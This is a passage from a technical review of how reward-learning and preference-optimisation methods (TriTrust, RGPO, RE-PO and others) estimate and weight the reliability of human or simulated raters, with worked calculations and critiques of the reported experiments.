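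Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 teachers, 100 of each size, for Walker-walk, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk. The teachers differed in their rationality coefficients, in how much they favoured the end of a recording, and in how often they accidentally gave the wrong answer. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, a range chosen to resemble the 12% to 37% observed in earlier human feedback.

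The spectral labels had fewer errors than majority-vote labels in about 90% of the crowds. The gain was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points at all three crowd sizes, and it was larger when the teachers' error rates varied more. The spectral labels were more accurate than the best single teacher in nearly all crowds.

To see whether such small gains matter, Chhan and colleagues trained agents with two crowds of 15. In one crowd, the spectral labels had an error rate about four percentage points lower than the majority vote. Agents trained on the spectral labels earned higher returns (total true reward) on all three robots tested, and on two of the robots they came close to agents trained on perfect labels. In the other crowd, the two kinds of labels were about equally accurate, and the agents' returns differed much less.

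The first crowd's gain was at the top of the usual range, so a typical crowd would probably benefit less. Each result is also the average of only six runs, because Chhan and colleagues dropped the two best and two worst of ten. The method also requires 15 teachers to judge every pair. With the same number of answers, an organiser could collect single judgements on 15 times as many pairs, but Chhan and colleagues did not compare the two plans.

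### A minority with a different goal

Chhan and colleagues also tested whether the weights could reveal a group of teachers with a different goal. They used a one-legged hopping robot and 15 simulated teachers. Eleven teachers judged recordings by how fast the robot moved forward, and four by how high it jumped. The robot had been trained on the average of the two goals, and the teachers compared 100 pairs of recordings from each of two points in its training.

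The weights separated the two groups after 25,000 training steps, with a boundary near zero, but no longer did after 100,000. By then the robot had learned both to move fast and to jump, so it usually jumped higher in the recordings in which it moved faster. The two groups therefore gave nearly the same answers.

A simplified calculation shows how the weights depend on this agreement. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and the two groups' answers have a correlation of c. Let x be the weight of each of the 11 teachers and y the weight of each of the four. For the leading eigenvector,

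λx = 11x + 4cy and λy = 11cx + 4y.

If c = −0.1, the four minority teachers' weights are −0.16 times those of the majority, so the method counts their votes slightly in reverse. If c = 0.9, their weights are 0.95 times those of the majority, so it treats all the teachers almost alike.

At 100,000 steps the groups' answers hardly differed, so no method could have used them to tell the groups apart. But the groups' goals had not changed, and they could disagree again over recordings in which the robot had to choose between speed and height. An organiser who wants to find such groups therefore needs pairs of recordings on which their goals conflict.

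Chhan and colleagues fitted bell curves to the weights to find the groups automatically among 150 teachers, split 110 to 40. They found two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. At 25,000 steps, combining the votes within each group gave labels with no errors for the majority and an error rate of about 1% for the minority, measured against each group's own goal.

### Asking only about uncertain actions

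*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) also saves effort, by choosing carefully which questions to ask. Teachers judge whether a single action was right or wrong. The agent also receives a true reward from its environment, so the teachers only speed up its learning.

Teacher l answers correctly with probability Cₗ, as in the one-coin model. Let dₗ be the number of times the teacher called action a right in state s, minus the number of times the teacher called it wrong. If π₀ is the policy that the agent has learned from the environment's reward, the combined policy is

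π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) Πₗ ( Cₗ / (1 − Cₗ) )^dₗ.

A "right" from a teacher with C = 0.9 multiplies an action's weight by 9. The same answer from a teacher with C = 0.3 multiplies the weight by 0.43, so the answer counts against the action. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds vote again, with the agent's own experience as the starting odds.

Erskine and colleagues estimate each Cₗ during training. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the teachers' reliabilities and estimating the probability that each action is best, much like EM, but it keeps a distribution over each reliability instead of a single value. In a small version of the game Pac-Man, agents that estimated reliability learned well whether the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that assumed a value of 0.8 did best when it was correct but poorly when it was wrong.

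The success at 0.2 is notable because a learner that relied only on the teachers' answers could mistake such teachers for ones who are right 80% of the time. The environment's reward probably prevented this mistake by giving the agent separate evidence about which actions work.

After each episode, the method asks only about the actions whose value is most uncertain. If there are N possible actions and p is the probability that a given one is best, uncertainty should peak at p = 1/N. The method therefore rescales p to

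p′ = p / ( p + (1 − p)/(N − 1) )

and measures uncertainty by the entropy −p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p′). With five actions, an action with p = 0.2 has the maximum uncertainty of 1, while one with p = 0.5 has 0.72.

Erskine and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, where the agent decides when to give insulin and how much. Four simulated teachers had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows the percentage of training time that three virtual patients' blood sugar stayed within the target range.

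| Patient | No teachers | Questions chosen at random | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having teachers, and choosing the questions added another five to eight points. This choice helped most in mazes where the agent had to pass through particular gates, and hardly mattered in a simulated taxi game with many good routes. The method stores a separate value for every state and action, so it does not yet apply to tasks with camera images or continuous movements.

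### One answer per pair

When each pair receives only one answer, the learner has to compare teachers through the reward model. *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) does this, and TriTrust (Hosseini and colleagues) develops the approach further. Both use the scaled-difference model with recordings as the items, so teacher k prefers recording i to j with probability σ(βₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)).

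Hosseini and colleagues call βₖ the learner's trust in teacher k, because it decides whether the learner follows, ignores or reverses that teacher's answers.

TriTrust adjusts the coefficients and the reward model together by following the slope of the log-likelihood. Let Δ = Rᵢ − Rⱼ, and let y = 1 if the teacher preferred i and 0 otherwise. The slope for βₖ, summed over teacher k's answers, is

Σ ( y − σ(βₖΔ) ) Δ.

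For a pair whose current scores differ by 2, the average contribution depends on the teacher as follows.

| Teacher | Average slope at βₖ = 1 | Average slope at βₖ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the higher-scoring recording | +0.24 | +1 |
| Chooses at random | −0.76 | 0 |
| Always prefers the lower-scoring recording | −1.76 | −1 |

A random teacher's coefficient βₖ falls to zero and stays there, while a reversed teacher's becomes negative. Each answer also pushes the score difference Δ by βₖ(y − σ(βₖΔ)). A negative βₖ reverses the direction of this push, so a reversed teacher's answers help train the reward model.

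TriTrust needs several adjustments to work in practice. It squeezes the coefficients into the range from −1 to 1 and divides them by the largest in absolute value, which fixes the scale. When it updates the reward model, it weights each teacher's answers by the absolute value of their coefficient divided by the average absolute value. If two teachers have coefficients of 1, one has −1 and two have 0.1, the weights are 1.56 for the first three and 0.16 for the other two. TriTrust trains the coefficients on unweighted answers, so these weights cannot influence them directly.

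Hosseini and colleagues trained a walking robot with two reliable teachers, two random ones and one reversed one. The full method reached a return of about 950, but stalled at about 550 without the weights. A version with flipped answers, much like Crowd-BT, reached about 850 and later fell to about 700. The weights therefore mattered more than the choice between flipped answers and scaled differences, although the simulated teachers followed the scaled model.

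### What the answers can determine

Hosseini and colleagues' theorem on scaled differences applies only when comparisons link all the recordings and shared pairs link the teachers.

The proof starts from two solutions that predict the same probabilities. For each teacher, βₖΔ must be equal in both solutions, so every score difference that the teacher judged changes by the same factor from one solution to the other. If two teachers judged the same pair, and its scores differ, their factors must be equal. Because shared pairs link all the teachers, one factor applies to all of them. Adding up the differences along a chain of compared recordings then shows that one set of scores is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. TriTrust's normalisation fixes the size of the factor, so only its sign and the constant shift remain undetermined.

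However, the theorem does not apply to the experiments with agents, because no two teachers judged the same pair. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that all the teachers' answers still train one shared reward model.

How well this replaces shared pairs depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, with weights w. Teacher k's answers then depend on the products βₖw, which can be determined from enough varied comparisons. The products for two teachers differ only by the ratio of their coefficients, so the learner can find that ratio without any shared pairs. If the model is a neural network that can give any recording any score, the learner may not be able to find this ratio, because the network could place each teacher's recordings on a separate scale.

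### The reliable majority

Overlap cannot resolve the label-swap ambiguity, and an agent trained on the reversed scores would learn to do the opposite of what the reliable teachers want.

TriTrust's starting point decides between the two solutions. All coefficients start out equal and all scores start at zero, so the first update treats every teacher alike. Suppose teacher k has a true coefficient βₖ and gives nₖ answers. For a pair with a small true difference D, this teacher picks the better recording with probability of about ½ + βₖD/4. The combined push on the scores is therefore in the right direction if

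Σₖ nₖβₖ > 0.

Once the scores point in one direction, the coefficients of the teachers who agree with them rise, and this reinforces the direction.

To test this, Hosseini and colleagues simulated four teachers who each judged 256 pairs of artificial recordings, with no agent involved. Reliable teachers had a true coefficient of 1, random ones 0 and reversed ones −1. The table shows how often, in 200 runs, the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward was above 0.5.

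| Teachers | Scores start at zero | Scores start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable teachers and one reversed one, the learned coefficients averaged 0.84 for the reliable teachers and −0.84 for the reversed one. When most teachers were reversed, the method treated them as reliable and reversed the reliable teacher's answers.

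Large random starting scores favour some direction before any teacher has answered, and the method then rates teachers as reliable if they happen to agree with that direction. Smaller random scores did little harm. When the starting differences were typically 0.5 or less, about what an ordinary neural network would produce, the method chose the right direction in at least 92% of runs in every mixture where reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones.

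Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 mixtures of ten teachers. Starting from zero, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Random teachers made little difference, although many of them could make the result less clear when the numbers of reliable and reversed teachers were close. The reliable teachers therefore do not have to be a majority of the whole group.

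Counting teachers was enough in these tests because the reliable and reversed teachers had equally strong coefficients and all gave the same number of answers. The sum above suggests that counting could fail in other cases. For example, the sum would be negative if one reversed teacher answered four times as many questions as each of three reliable teachers. A few comparisons with known answers could determine the direction, as five test questions per rater did for Crowd-BT. Hosseini and colleagues leave this kind of check to future work.

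### Results on control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues next trained agents with four simulated teachers, three reliable and one reversed. They compared TriTrust with PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on, which treats all answers alike. They also compared it with two methods that handle wrong answers without regard to who gave them. RIME filters out or reverses answers that strongly contradict the reward model, and MCP blends pairs of recordings to dilute errors.

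In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole. TriTrust succeeded in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a task where a robot had to run, TriTrust earned a return of about 800, while RIME, the best of the other three, earned at most 570. TriTrust's success rate at opening a door also stayed high, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

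Part of the reason is that pooling the answers distorts the scores. If a quarter of the answers come from a reversed teacher, the better recording wins at most 75% of the time, however large the difference. A true difference of 1 is then estimated as 0.47, and a true difference of 10 as only 1.10. The order is still right, but the agent has much less reason to prefer a large improvement to a small one.

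When a random teacher replaced the reversed one, agents trained with each of the methods learned to sweep the object, and TriTrust's lead shrank. Hosseini and colleagues note that RIME and MCP were not designed for teachers who are consistently wrong, so the reversed teacher was an especially hard test for them. These comparisons also leave out methods that estimate each teacher's reliability.

Another experiment supports the idea that a reversed teacher is more useful than a random one. On the walking task with 500 comparisons, an agent trained by two reliable teachers, two random teachers and one reversed teacher earned a return of 533. With a third random teacher in place of the reversed one, the return was 263. Across four such pairs of groups, those with the reversed teacher averaged 98 points more at 500 comparisons and 36 more at 1,000, but the advantage disappeared by 3,000. Each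 figure comes from only five runs, and in one of the four pairs the reversed teacher did not help.

### Evidence from simulated teachers

The restaurant test and the agent experiments by Zhang and Kashima, Chhan, Erskine, Hosseini and their colleagues used no human teachers. In several of them, the simulated teachers followed the same model that the method fitted. The restaurant teachers and TriTrust's teachers chose according to a logistic function of the true score difference, each with one fixed coefficient. Erskine's teachers had fixed reliabilities, as the fitted model assumes. Such tests show whether an algorithm can recover parameters that exist, but they provide little evidence about whether those parameters describe people.

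Chhan and colleagues' experiment was a somewhat harder test. The spectral meta-learner assumes conditional independence, but most of these simulated teachers erred more on close pairs, so they tended to get the same pairs wrong. The method still did better than majority voting. However, the teachers shared no misconception about what good walking looks like, so the experiment tested only the dependence that arises because some pairs are harder to judge.

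Human teachers may also be reliable on only part of a task. *The Expertise Problem* points out that an answer's value depends on both the teacher and how well that teacher knows the relevant part. Someone might judge a robot's balance well and its grip badly. A single reliability coefficient for that teacher would average the two. Hosseini and colleagues suggest coefficients that vary with the situation as a next step. Deep Crowd-BT can in principle represent some of this variation because it gives every answer its own reliability, but each simulated teacher in its experiments was equally accurate on everything.

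In a user study, researchers fitted rationality coefficients to real people's feedback, which improved the learned rewards even though people's errors were partly systematic. They compared types of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons, and did not try to tell good teachers from bad ones. Erskine et al. and Chhan et al. both plan to test their methods with people.

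## 2025 and 2026: weighting the people who rate language models

Most of the agents above learned from simulated teachers, whereas developers of language models work largely with comparisons made by real people. Raters pick the better of two responses to a prompt and often say how much better it is. They differ in care and knowledge, so estimating their reliability seems an obvious step. But Dawid and Skene's method needs several answers for each pair and a record of who gave them, and few public datasets have both.

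### Who rated what

One reason is the cost of repeated answers. For its first HelpSteer dataset, the chip company NVIDIA had one person rate each response. For two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, the rater was the language model GPT-4, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Publishers who collect several answers often release only the combined result. This was true of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 until Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual answers.

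*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair, so each rater gave about 184 answers on average, and every rater has an identifier. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of the same name, for which about 1,000 people scored single responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores serves as a preference. The individual scores in this dataset don't identify the rater.

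Raters agree only moderately. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2, using a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Raters favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

Agreement is much higher in cleaned datasets. For the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the instructions and removed some answers and raters, and to 0.791 after it dropped the remaining contested samples. Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has a kappa of 0.890. These figures partly reflect the cleaning itself, because in both projects up to five people rated each item and NVIDIA kept the three answers that agreed most. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three would always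 agree, so this rule would produce perfect agreement from random answers.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ the probability that a fixed copy from before training gives to it. DPO minimises −log σ(h) for each pair, where

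h = c [ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ]

and c is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry model with c log(π/π₀) as a response's score. Each pair pushes h upwards with a strength of 1 − σ(h), which is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. A pair on which raters split three to two therefore has as much influence as one on which all five agreed.

### RGPO: from votes to training weights

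*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which first applies Dawid and Skene's model to the votes. Each pair has one of three true classes: A is better, the two are tied, or B is better. Each rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix, which RGPO estimates by EM together with the class frequencies. RGPO then assigns each pair its most probable class and discards the ties, because DPO needs a winner.

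The second stage gives each remaining pair a weight. Rater j's reliability score is the average of the matrix's diagonal,

qⱼ = (1/3) Σₖ θⱼ(k, k).

RGPO sets aside the tie votes on the pair and adds up the scores of the raters who chose A and of those who chose B. If P is A's share of the total, the agreement on the pair is one minus the entropy,

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

and the pair's loss in DPO is multiplied by

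½ ( tanh(s/λ) + 1 ),

where λ is a constant that Huang and colleagues set to 1. The table gives the resulting weights for four equally reliable raters.

| Votes | Agreement s | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The formula discounts disagreement only mildly, so an evenly split pair that passes the first stage keeps 57% of the influence of a unanimous one. Some evenly split pairs do pass, such as one where two raters preferred one answer about keeping food warm and two preferred the other, and RGPO still labeled one of them as better.

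The raters' reliability makes little difference to these weights. If three raters with scores of 0.65 agree and a fourth dissents, the pair's weight is 0.56 when the dissenter's score is 0.8 and 0.63 when it is 0.5. Each rater also counts in proportion to their score, not its log-odds, so a rater who always reverses the answer gets zero weight instead of negative weight. Reliability matters much more in the first stage, where the full confusion matrices determine which response wins.

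### What the scores measure

On MultiPref, the scores averaged 0.646, and most lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues traced the few scores below 0.4 mainly to raters who had labelled very few pairs. Such low scores follow from the M-step. If a rater has given only one answer, the M-step assigns that answer a probability of 1 in every row of the rater's matrix, so one diagonal entry is 1 and the other two are 0. The score is then 1/3 whether the answer was right or wrong. A spammer, whose answers do not depend on the truth, also scores 1/3, so the score cannot distinguish spammers from new raters.

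The middle row of the matrix is another difficulty, because the model doesn't require pairs in the "tie" class to contain responses of equal quality. The class may instead collect the pairs on which raters split, and a careful rater may seldom answer "tie" on those. In that case, a third of the score would reflect how readily a person uses the tie option. A rater who is right on 85% of the pairs with a clear winner, but answers "tie" on only 25% of the pairs in the "tie" class, scores 0.65, about the average on MultiPref.

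Huang and colleagues also write that the scores "account for the difficulty of comparison tasks", because the method estimates them jointly with the true preferences. But the model has no term for difficulty. Suppose two equally skilled raters are each right on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If four-fifths of the first rater's pairs are easy but only one-fifth of the second's are, their accuracies are 84% and 66%, and the model attributes the whole gap to a difference in skill. Joint estimation reduces the penalty for rating hard pairs, since a wrong answer counts less against a rater when the true class is uncertain, but does not remove it. Random assignment would help more, because all raters with many answers would get a similar mix of pairs. GLAD, described above, includes a term for difficulty.

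### Mixed results

Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO and two of its variants. SimPO drops DPO's fixed copy of the model and adjusts for response length, and IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. In the runs without RGPO, they chose the preferred response in each pair by an equal vote. Other language models then judged the trained models' answers against those of older GPT-4 versions, on 805 instructions from AlpacaEval 2 and 500 harder queries from Arena-Hard. The table gives the trained models' win percentages without and with RGPO. The AlpacaEval 2 percentages are corrected for answer length.

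| Model and method | MultiPref, AlpacaEval 2 | MultiPref, Arena-Hard | HelpSteer2, AlpacaEval 2 | HelpSteer2, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 |
| Llama, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 |
| Llama, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| Qwen, DPO | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
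| Qwen, SimPO | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| Qwen, IPO | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

Counting the uncorrected win rates as well, RGPO raised 32 of 36 figures and lowered four. Only 15 of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those were with SimPO. The largest gains came in runs where training had made the model much worse. RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 6.1% to 26.1%, which is still below the 36.9% it had before any of this training. Qwen started at 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2, and none of the HelpSteer2 runs matched that, with or without RGPO. With DPO and IPO, the typical gain was one to three points. The listed settings include only one random seed, so it is unclear how much of a gain of that size would remain if the models were retrained.

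### Does the gain come from knowing the raters?

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the position of an answer in the data as a rater. Everyone's first answer belongs to "rater 0", the second to "rater 1", and so on up to six. They say these are stand-ins for people, but argue that the stand-ins carry useful information because their estimated scores range from 0.479 to 0.699, they differ in how they use the rating scale, and RGPO improved the results.

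Each of these six "raters" mixes the answers of many people from a pool of about 1,000, so differences among them need not reflect anyone's skill. They may instead come from NVIDIA's procedure, which asked three people about each sample and added two more only when the first three differed by more than two points. The average of 3.41 answers per sample implies that this happened for about a fifth of the samples. If the columns keep the order of recruitment, the later ones contain answers almost entirely to contested samples. Because the model has no difficulty term, it would attribute the effect of those samples to the rater.

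The gains on HelpSteer2 therefore suggest that RGPO can improve results without identifying reliable people. With DPO, RGPO raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 result by 3.0 points on HelpSteer2 and 2.8 on MultiPref, and Qwen's by 2.1 and 1.1. A direct test would be to shuffle the rater identifiers on MultiPref and run RGPO again, but Huang and colleagues do not report one.

Discarding contested pairs is a likely alternative explanation. An equal vote left 12.3% of MultiPref's pairs tied, while RGPO left 29.0% tied. On HelpSteer2, the shares were 11.7% and 31.9%. Because tied pairs were discarded, RGPO trained on 19% fewer MultiPref pairs (7,424 instead of 9,177). Training time per epoch also fell by 19%. Huang and colleagues credit this to cleaner data and the new weights, but the smaller number of pairs accounts for all of it.

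They tested versions of the method with parts removed, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref. They also ran a control that still counted raters' votes equally but removed answers that raters had marked as "not confident" or a "random guess".

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal vote, unsure answers removed | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
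| Equal vote, with pair weights | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Estimated classes, no pair weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

The pair weights did not help on their own. They added about a point once the estimated classes were in place, and even that gain may not depend on the weights' exact form. With λ = 3, which makes the weights nearly equal, the corrected AlpacaEval 2 figure was higher still, at 39.1, though Arena-Hard fell to 45.2. Most of the gain came with the estimated classes, which change both the winner of some pairs and which pairs remain.

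Huang and colleagues conclude from the control that RGPO does more than remove low-confidence samples. The control does show that removing self-declared guesses is not enough, but it removed only 1,712 of 41,844 answers, or 4%. A pair that loses one of its four answers usually still has a winner, so the control can have dropped only a few pairs, whereas RGPO trained on 1,753 fewer. Raters can also be confident and still disagree, so removing guesses leaves some split pairs in the data. A fairer control would keep the equal vote and discard the 1,753 most evenly split pairs. Until someone runs it, it is unclear how much of RGPO's gain comes from judging the raters, and the share could be small.

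### RE-PO: checking each answer against the model

RGPO needs several answers to each pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, need only one, because they compare it with the opinion of the language model in training. Their method, Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, is Crowd-BT with DPO's scores in place of fixed item scores, and η is again the probability that a rater reports the true preference. If p = σ(h) is the model's current probability that the recorded choice is the better response, the E-step gives the probability that the record is correct:

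w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ).

The M-step sets each rater's η to the average w of that rater's answers, which in practice is tracked with a running average. It also trains the model on a mixed loss that gives weight w to the recorded preference and 1 − w to its opposite. The push on h is then w − p, whereas in ordinary DPO it is 1 − p. For a rater with η = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Model's probability p for the recorded choice | Probability w that the record is correct | Push in RE-PO | Push in DPO |
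|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

An answer that the model finds very implausible has almost no effect on training. For any η above one half, w is larger than p, so the net push still weakly favours the recorded choice even when w is low, although Cao and colleagues describe training as changing direction in that case.

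Some of the low probabilities that RE-PO assigns to preference labels are clearly justified. In one example, the model was told to give the topic of a text as a single number and nothing else. Both responses began with the right number and added an explanation, but the one labelled as better also included a series of invented problems, several of them solved wrongly. RE-PO estimated a 4% chance that this label was correct.

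The method risks circular judgement because it counts a rater as reliable for agreeing with the model. Cao and colleagues prove that each rater's estimated reliability, η, converges to its true value from any starting point if the model already matches the true preferences and isn't indifferent on every pair. This condition removes half of Dawid and Skene's problem, because it amounts to scoring raters against a known answer key. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could give wrong answers high confidence. When they added artificial errors to labels from GPT-4o, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, but those errors were random, as the method assumes.

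RE-PO's best-known results also don't test whether it can tell raters apart, because the main training sets have no rater identities. Cao and colleagues instead gave all the answers a single η. This still raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Mistral model trained with DPO from 28.5% to 35.5%. The gain depends heavily on the starting value of η, which was 0.9 for this result. Starting at 0.75 gave 31.1%, and starting at 0.99 gave 30.9%.

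A separate η for each person should help in principle. Suppose the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 0.3. That choice is correct with probability 0.89 if the rater has η = 0.95, and 0.34 if the rater has η = 0.55. Using their average η of 0.75 for both raters gives 0.56 in each case.

On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues did fit a separate η for each of the 227 raters, and the win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. The gains held when a different language model acted as judge. But they report no run on MultiPref with a single shared η, so it is again unknown how much knowing each rater's identity helped. Most raters' η estimates ended near 1, with a tail of lower ones. A higher starting value moved the main group closer to 1. The theorem implies that the starting value should not matter, so the estimates had probably not converged.

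### Ordinary users as raters

Chatbot companies also have a much larger pool of raters: their users. OpenAI sometimes shows a ChatGPT user two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to choose carefully. Each user writes their own prompts, so the company cannot insert test questions or compare two users on the same pair.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. A user who pays attention should choose the stronger model's response more often. If attentive users prefer it with probability μ, then a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

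½ + η(μ − ½).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with η = 0.2 would choose it about 27 times. The method uses only how often each user sides with each model, not the prompts or responses. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and Bayes' rule then gives a distribution for each user's η.

The familiar problem of scale returns, because η and μ affect the choices only through the product η(μ − ½). A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 has the same choice probabilities as a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li resolve this by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. These comparisons work like gold-standard questions, except that they test the pair of models instead of each rater. Because μ is assumed to be the same for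 everyone, a user whose requests suit the weaker model, or who likes its style, would look careless.

Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 answers each, using a reward model to decide what an attentive user would choose. They trained a language model by DPO, either on all the answers or on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table gives each trained model's win rate over the original model. The last column is for filtering by true attentiveness, which is known only because the users are simulated.

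| μ | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter recovers more than half of the possible gain when the models differ and none of it when they are equally good. Because the filter uses only each user's record, this experiment, unlike those with RGPO and RE-PO, shows that identifying careless raters can improve a language model. But its users had a fixed chance of answering at random, which is exactly the kind of carelessness the rater model assumes.

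### What the laboratories disclose

The companies behind leading models rarely say publicly whether they weight or remove their raters. Wang and colleagues observed in *HelpSteer2* that most developers, including those who publish their models, give little detail about their preference data. Meta disclosed that it had used over a million comparisons for Llama 2. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) surveys the main technical reports and finds that developers select raters, check them and combine their judgments in very different ways, often without saying why.

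NVIDIA is more open than most about how it handles unreliable raters, and it removes answers instead of weighting them. For HelpSteer2, its contractor Scale AI removed the answers of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. This and later filtering excluded about half of the answers collected. HelpSteer3-Preference had more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with stricter entry requirements for science, programming and languages other than English. NVIDIA averaged the three answers that agreed most and dropped a pair of responses if those three differed by more than two points.

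These rules resemble a reliability model in which every weight is zero or one. They take little computation and don't need EM, but they rely just as much on the majority being right, and they delete the disagreements that others would need to check whether it is. Coyne notes that developers can instead test raters against answers they wrote themselves, which measures how well raters reproduce the company's judgement. Checking raters against each other makes sense only if there is a right answer for them to agree on.

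## Shared mistakes and real differences of opinion

Most of the methods so far judge raters by comparing them with each other or with a model trained on their answers. This works if raters make mistakes independently and each question has one right answer. If either condition fails, the votes show much the same pattern, with some raters repeatedly agreeing or disagreeing in ways that the estimated truth cannot explain.

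### Three copies and two independent raters

Suppose five raters answer yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time. Two of them work alone and are each right 90% of the time. The other three copy the same source, such as a chatbot, which is right 60% of the time.

The copies always form a majority, so the majority vote is the source's answer on every question. When EM starts from that vote, it gives each copy an accuracy of 1. An independent rater agrees with the source on 58% of questions (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), so EM estimates that rater's accuracy as 0.58. The copies now have infinite weight, and EM stops there. It ranks the copies above the more accurate independent raters, and its answers are right 60% of the time. Using the two independent raters' answer when they agree, and the source's when they don't, would give the right answer 91.8% of the time.

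A better starting point would not help. Three independent raters who were each right 60% of the time would all agree on only 28% of questions, but the copies agree on every one. The one-coin model cannot represent copying, so it treats their agreement as evidence of perfect accuracy. Under that model, the votes on a typical question are about three times as probable with the wrong estimates as with the true accuracies, and this ratio compounds with each additional question.

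The agreement rates do show that the model fits badly. Under the model, twice the agreement rate between two raters, minus 1, should equal the product of their edges. Multiplying this figure for two copies by the figure for the two independent raters should therefore give the same result as pairing each copy with a different independent rater and multiplying those two figures, because both products contain the same four edges. But the first product is 1 × 0.64 = 0.64, and the second is 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.026.

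An organiser who knows which raters copied can easily correct the estimates by counting the three copies as one rater. The agreement rates are then 58%, 58% and 82%, and the calculation for three raters gives the correct accuracies of 60%, 90% and 90%.

But the same votes can arise with no copying and no mistakes. Suppose the questions are matters of taste. Three raters share one taste and always report it. The other two share a different taste, which each reports correctly 90% of the time, and the two tastes agree on 60% of questions. Every combination of votes then has exactly the same probability as before, so nobody can tell from the votes alone which situation produced them.

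### Crowd workers with a chatbot

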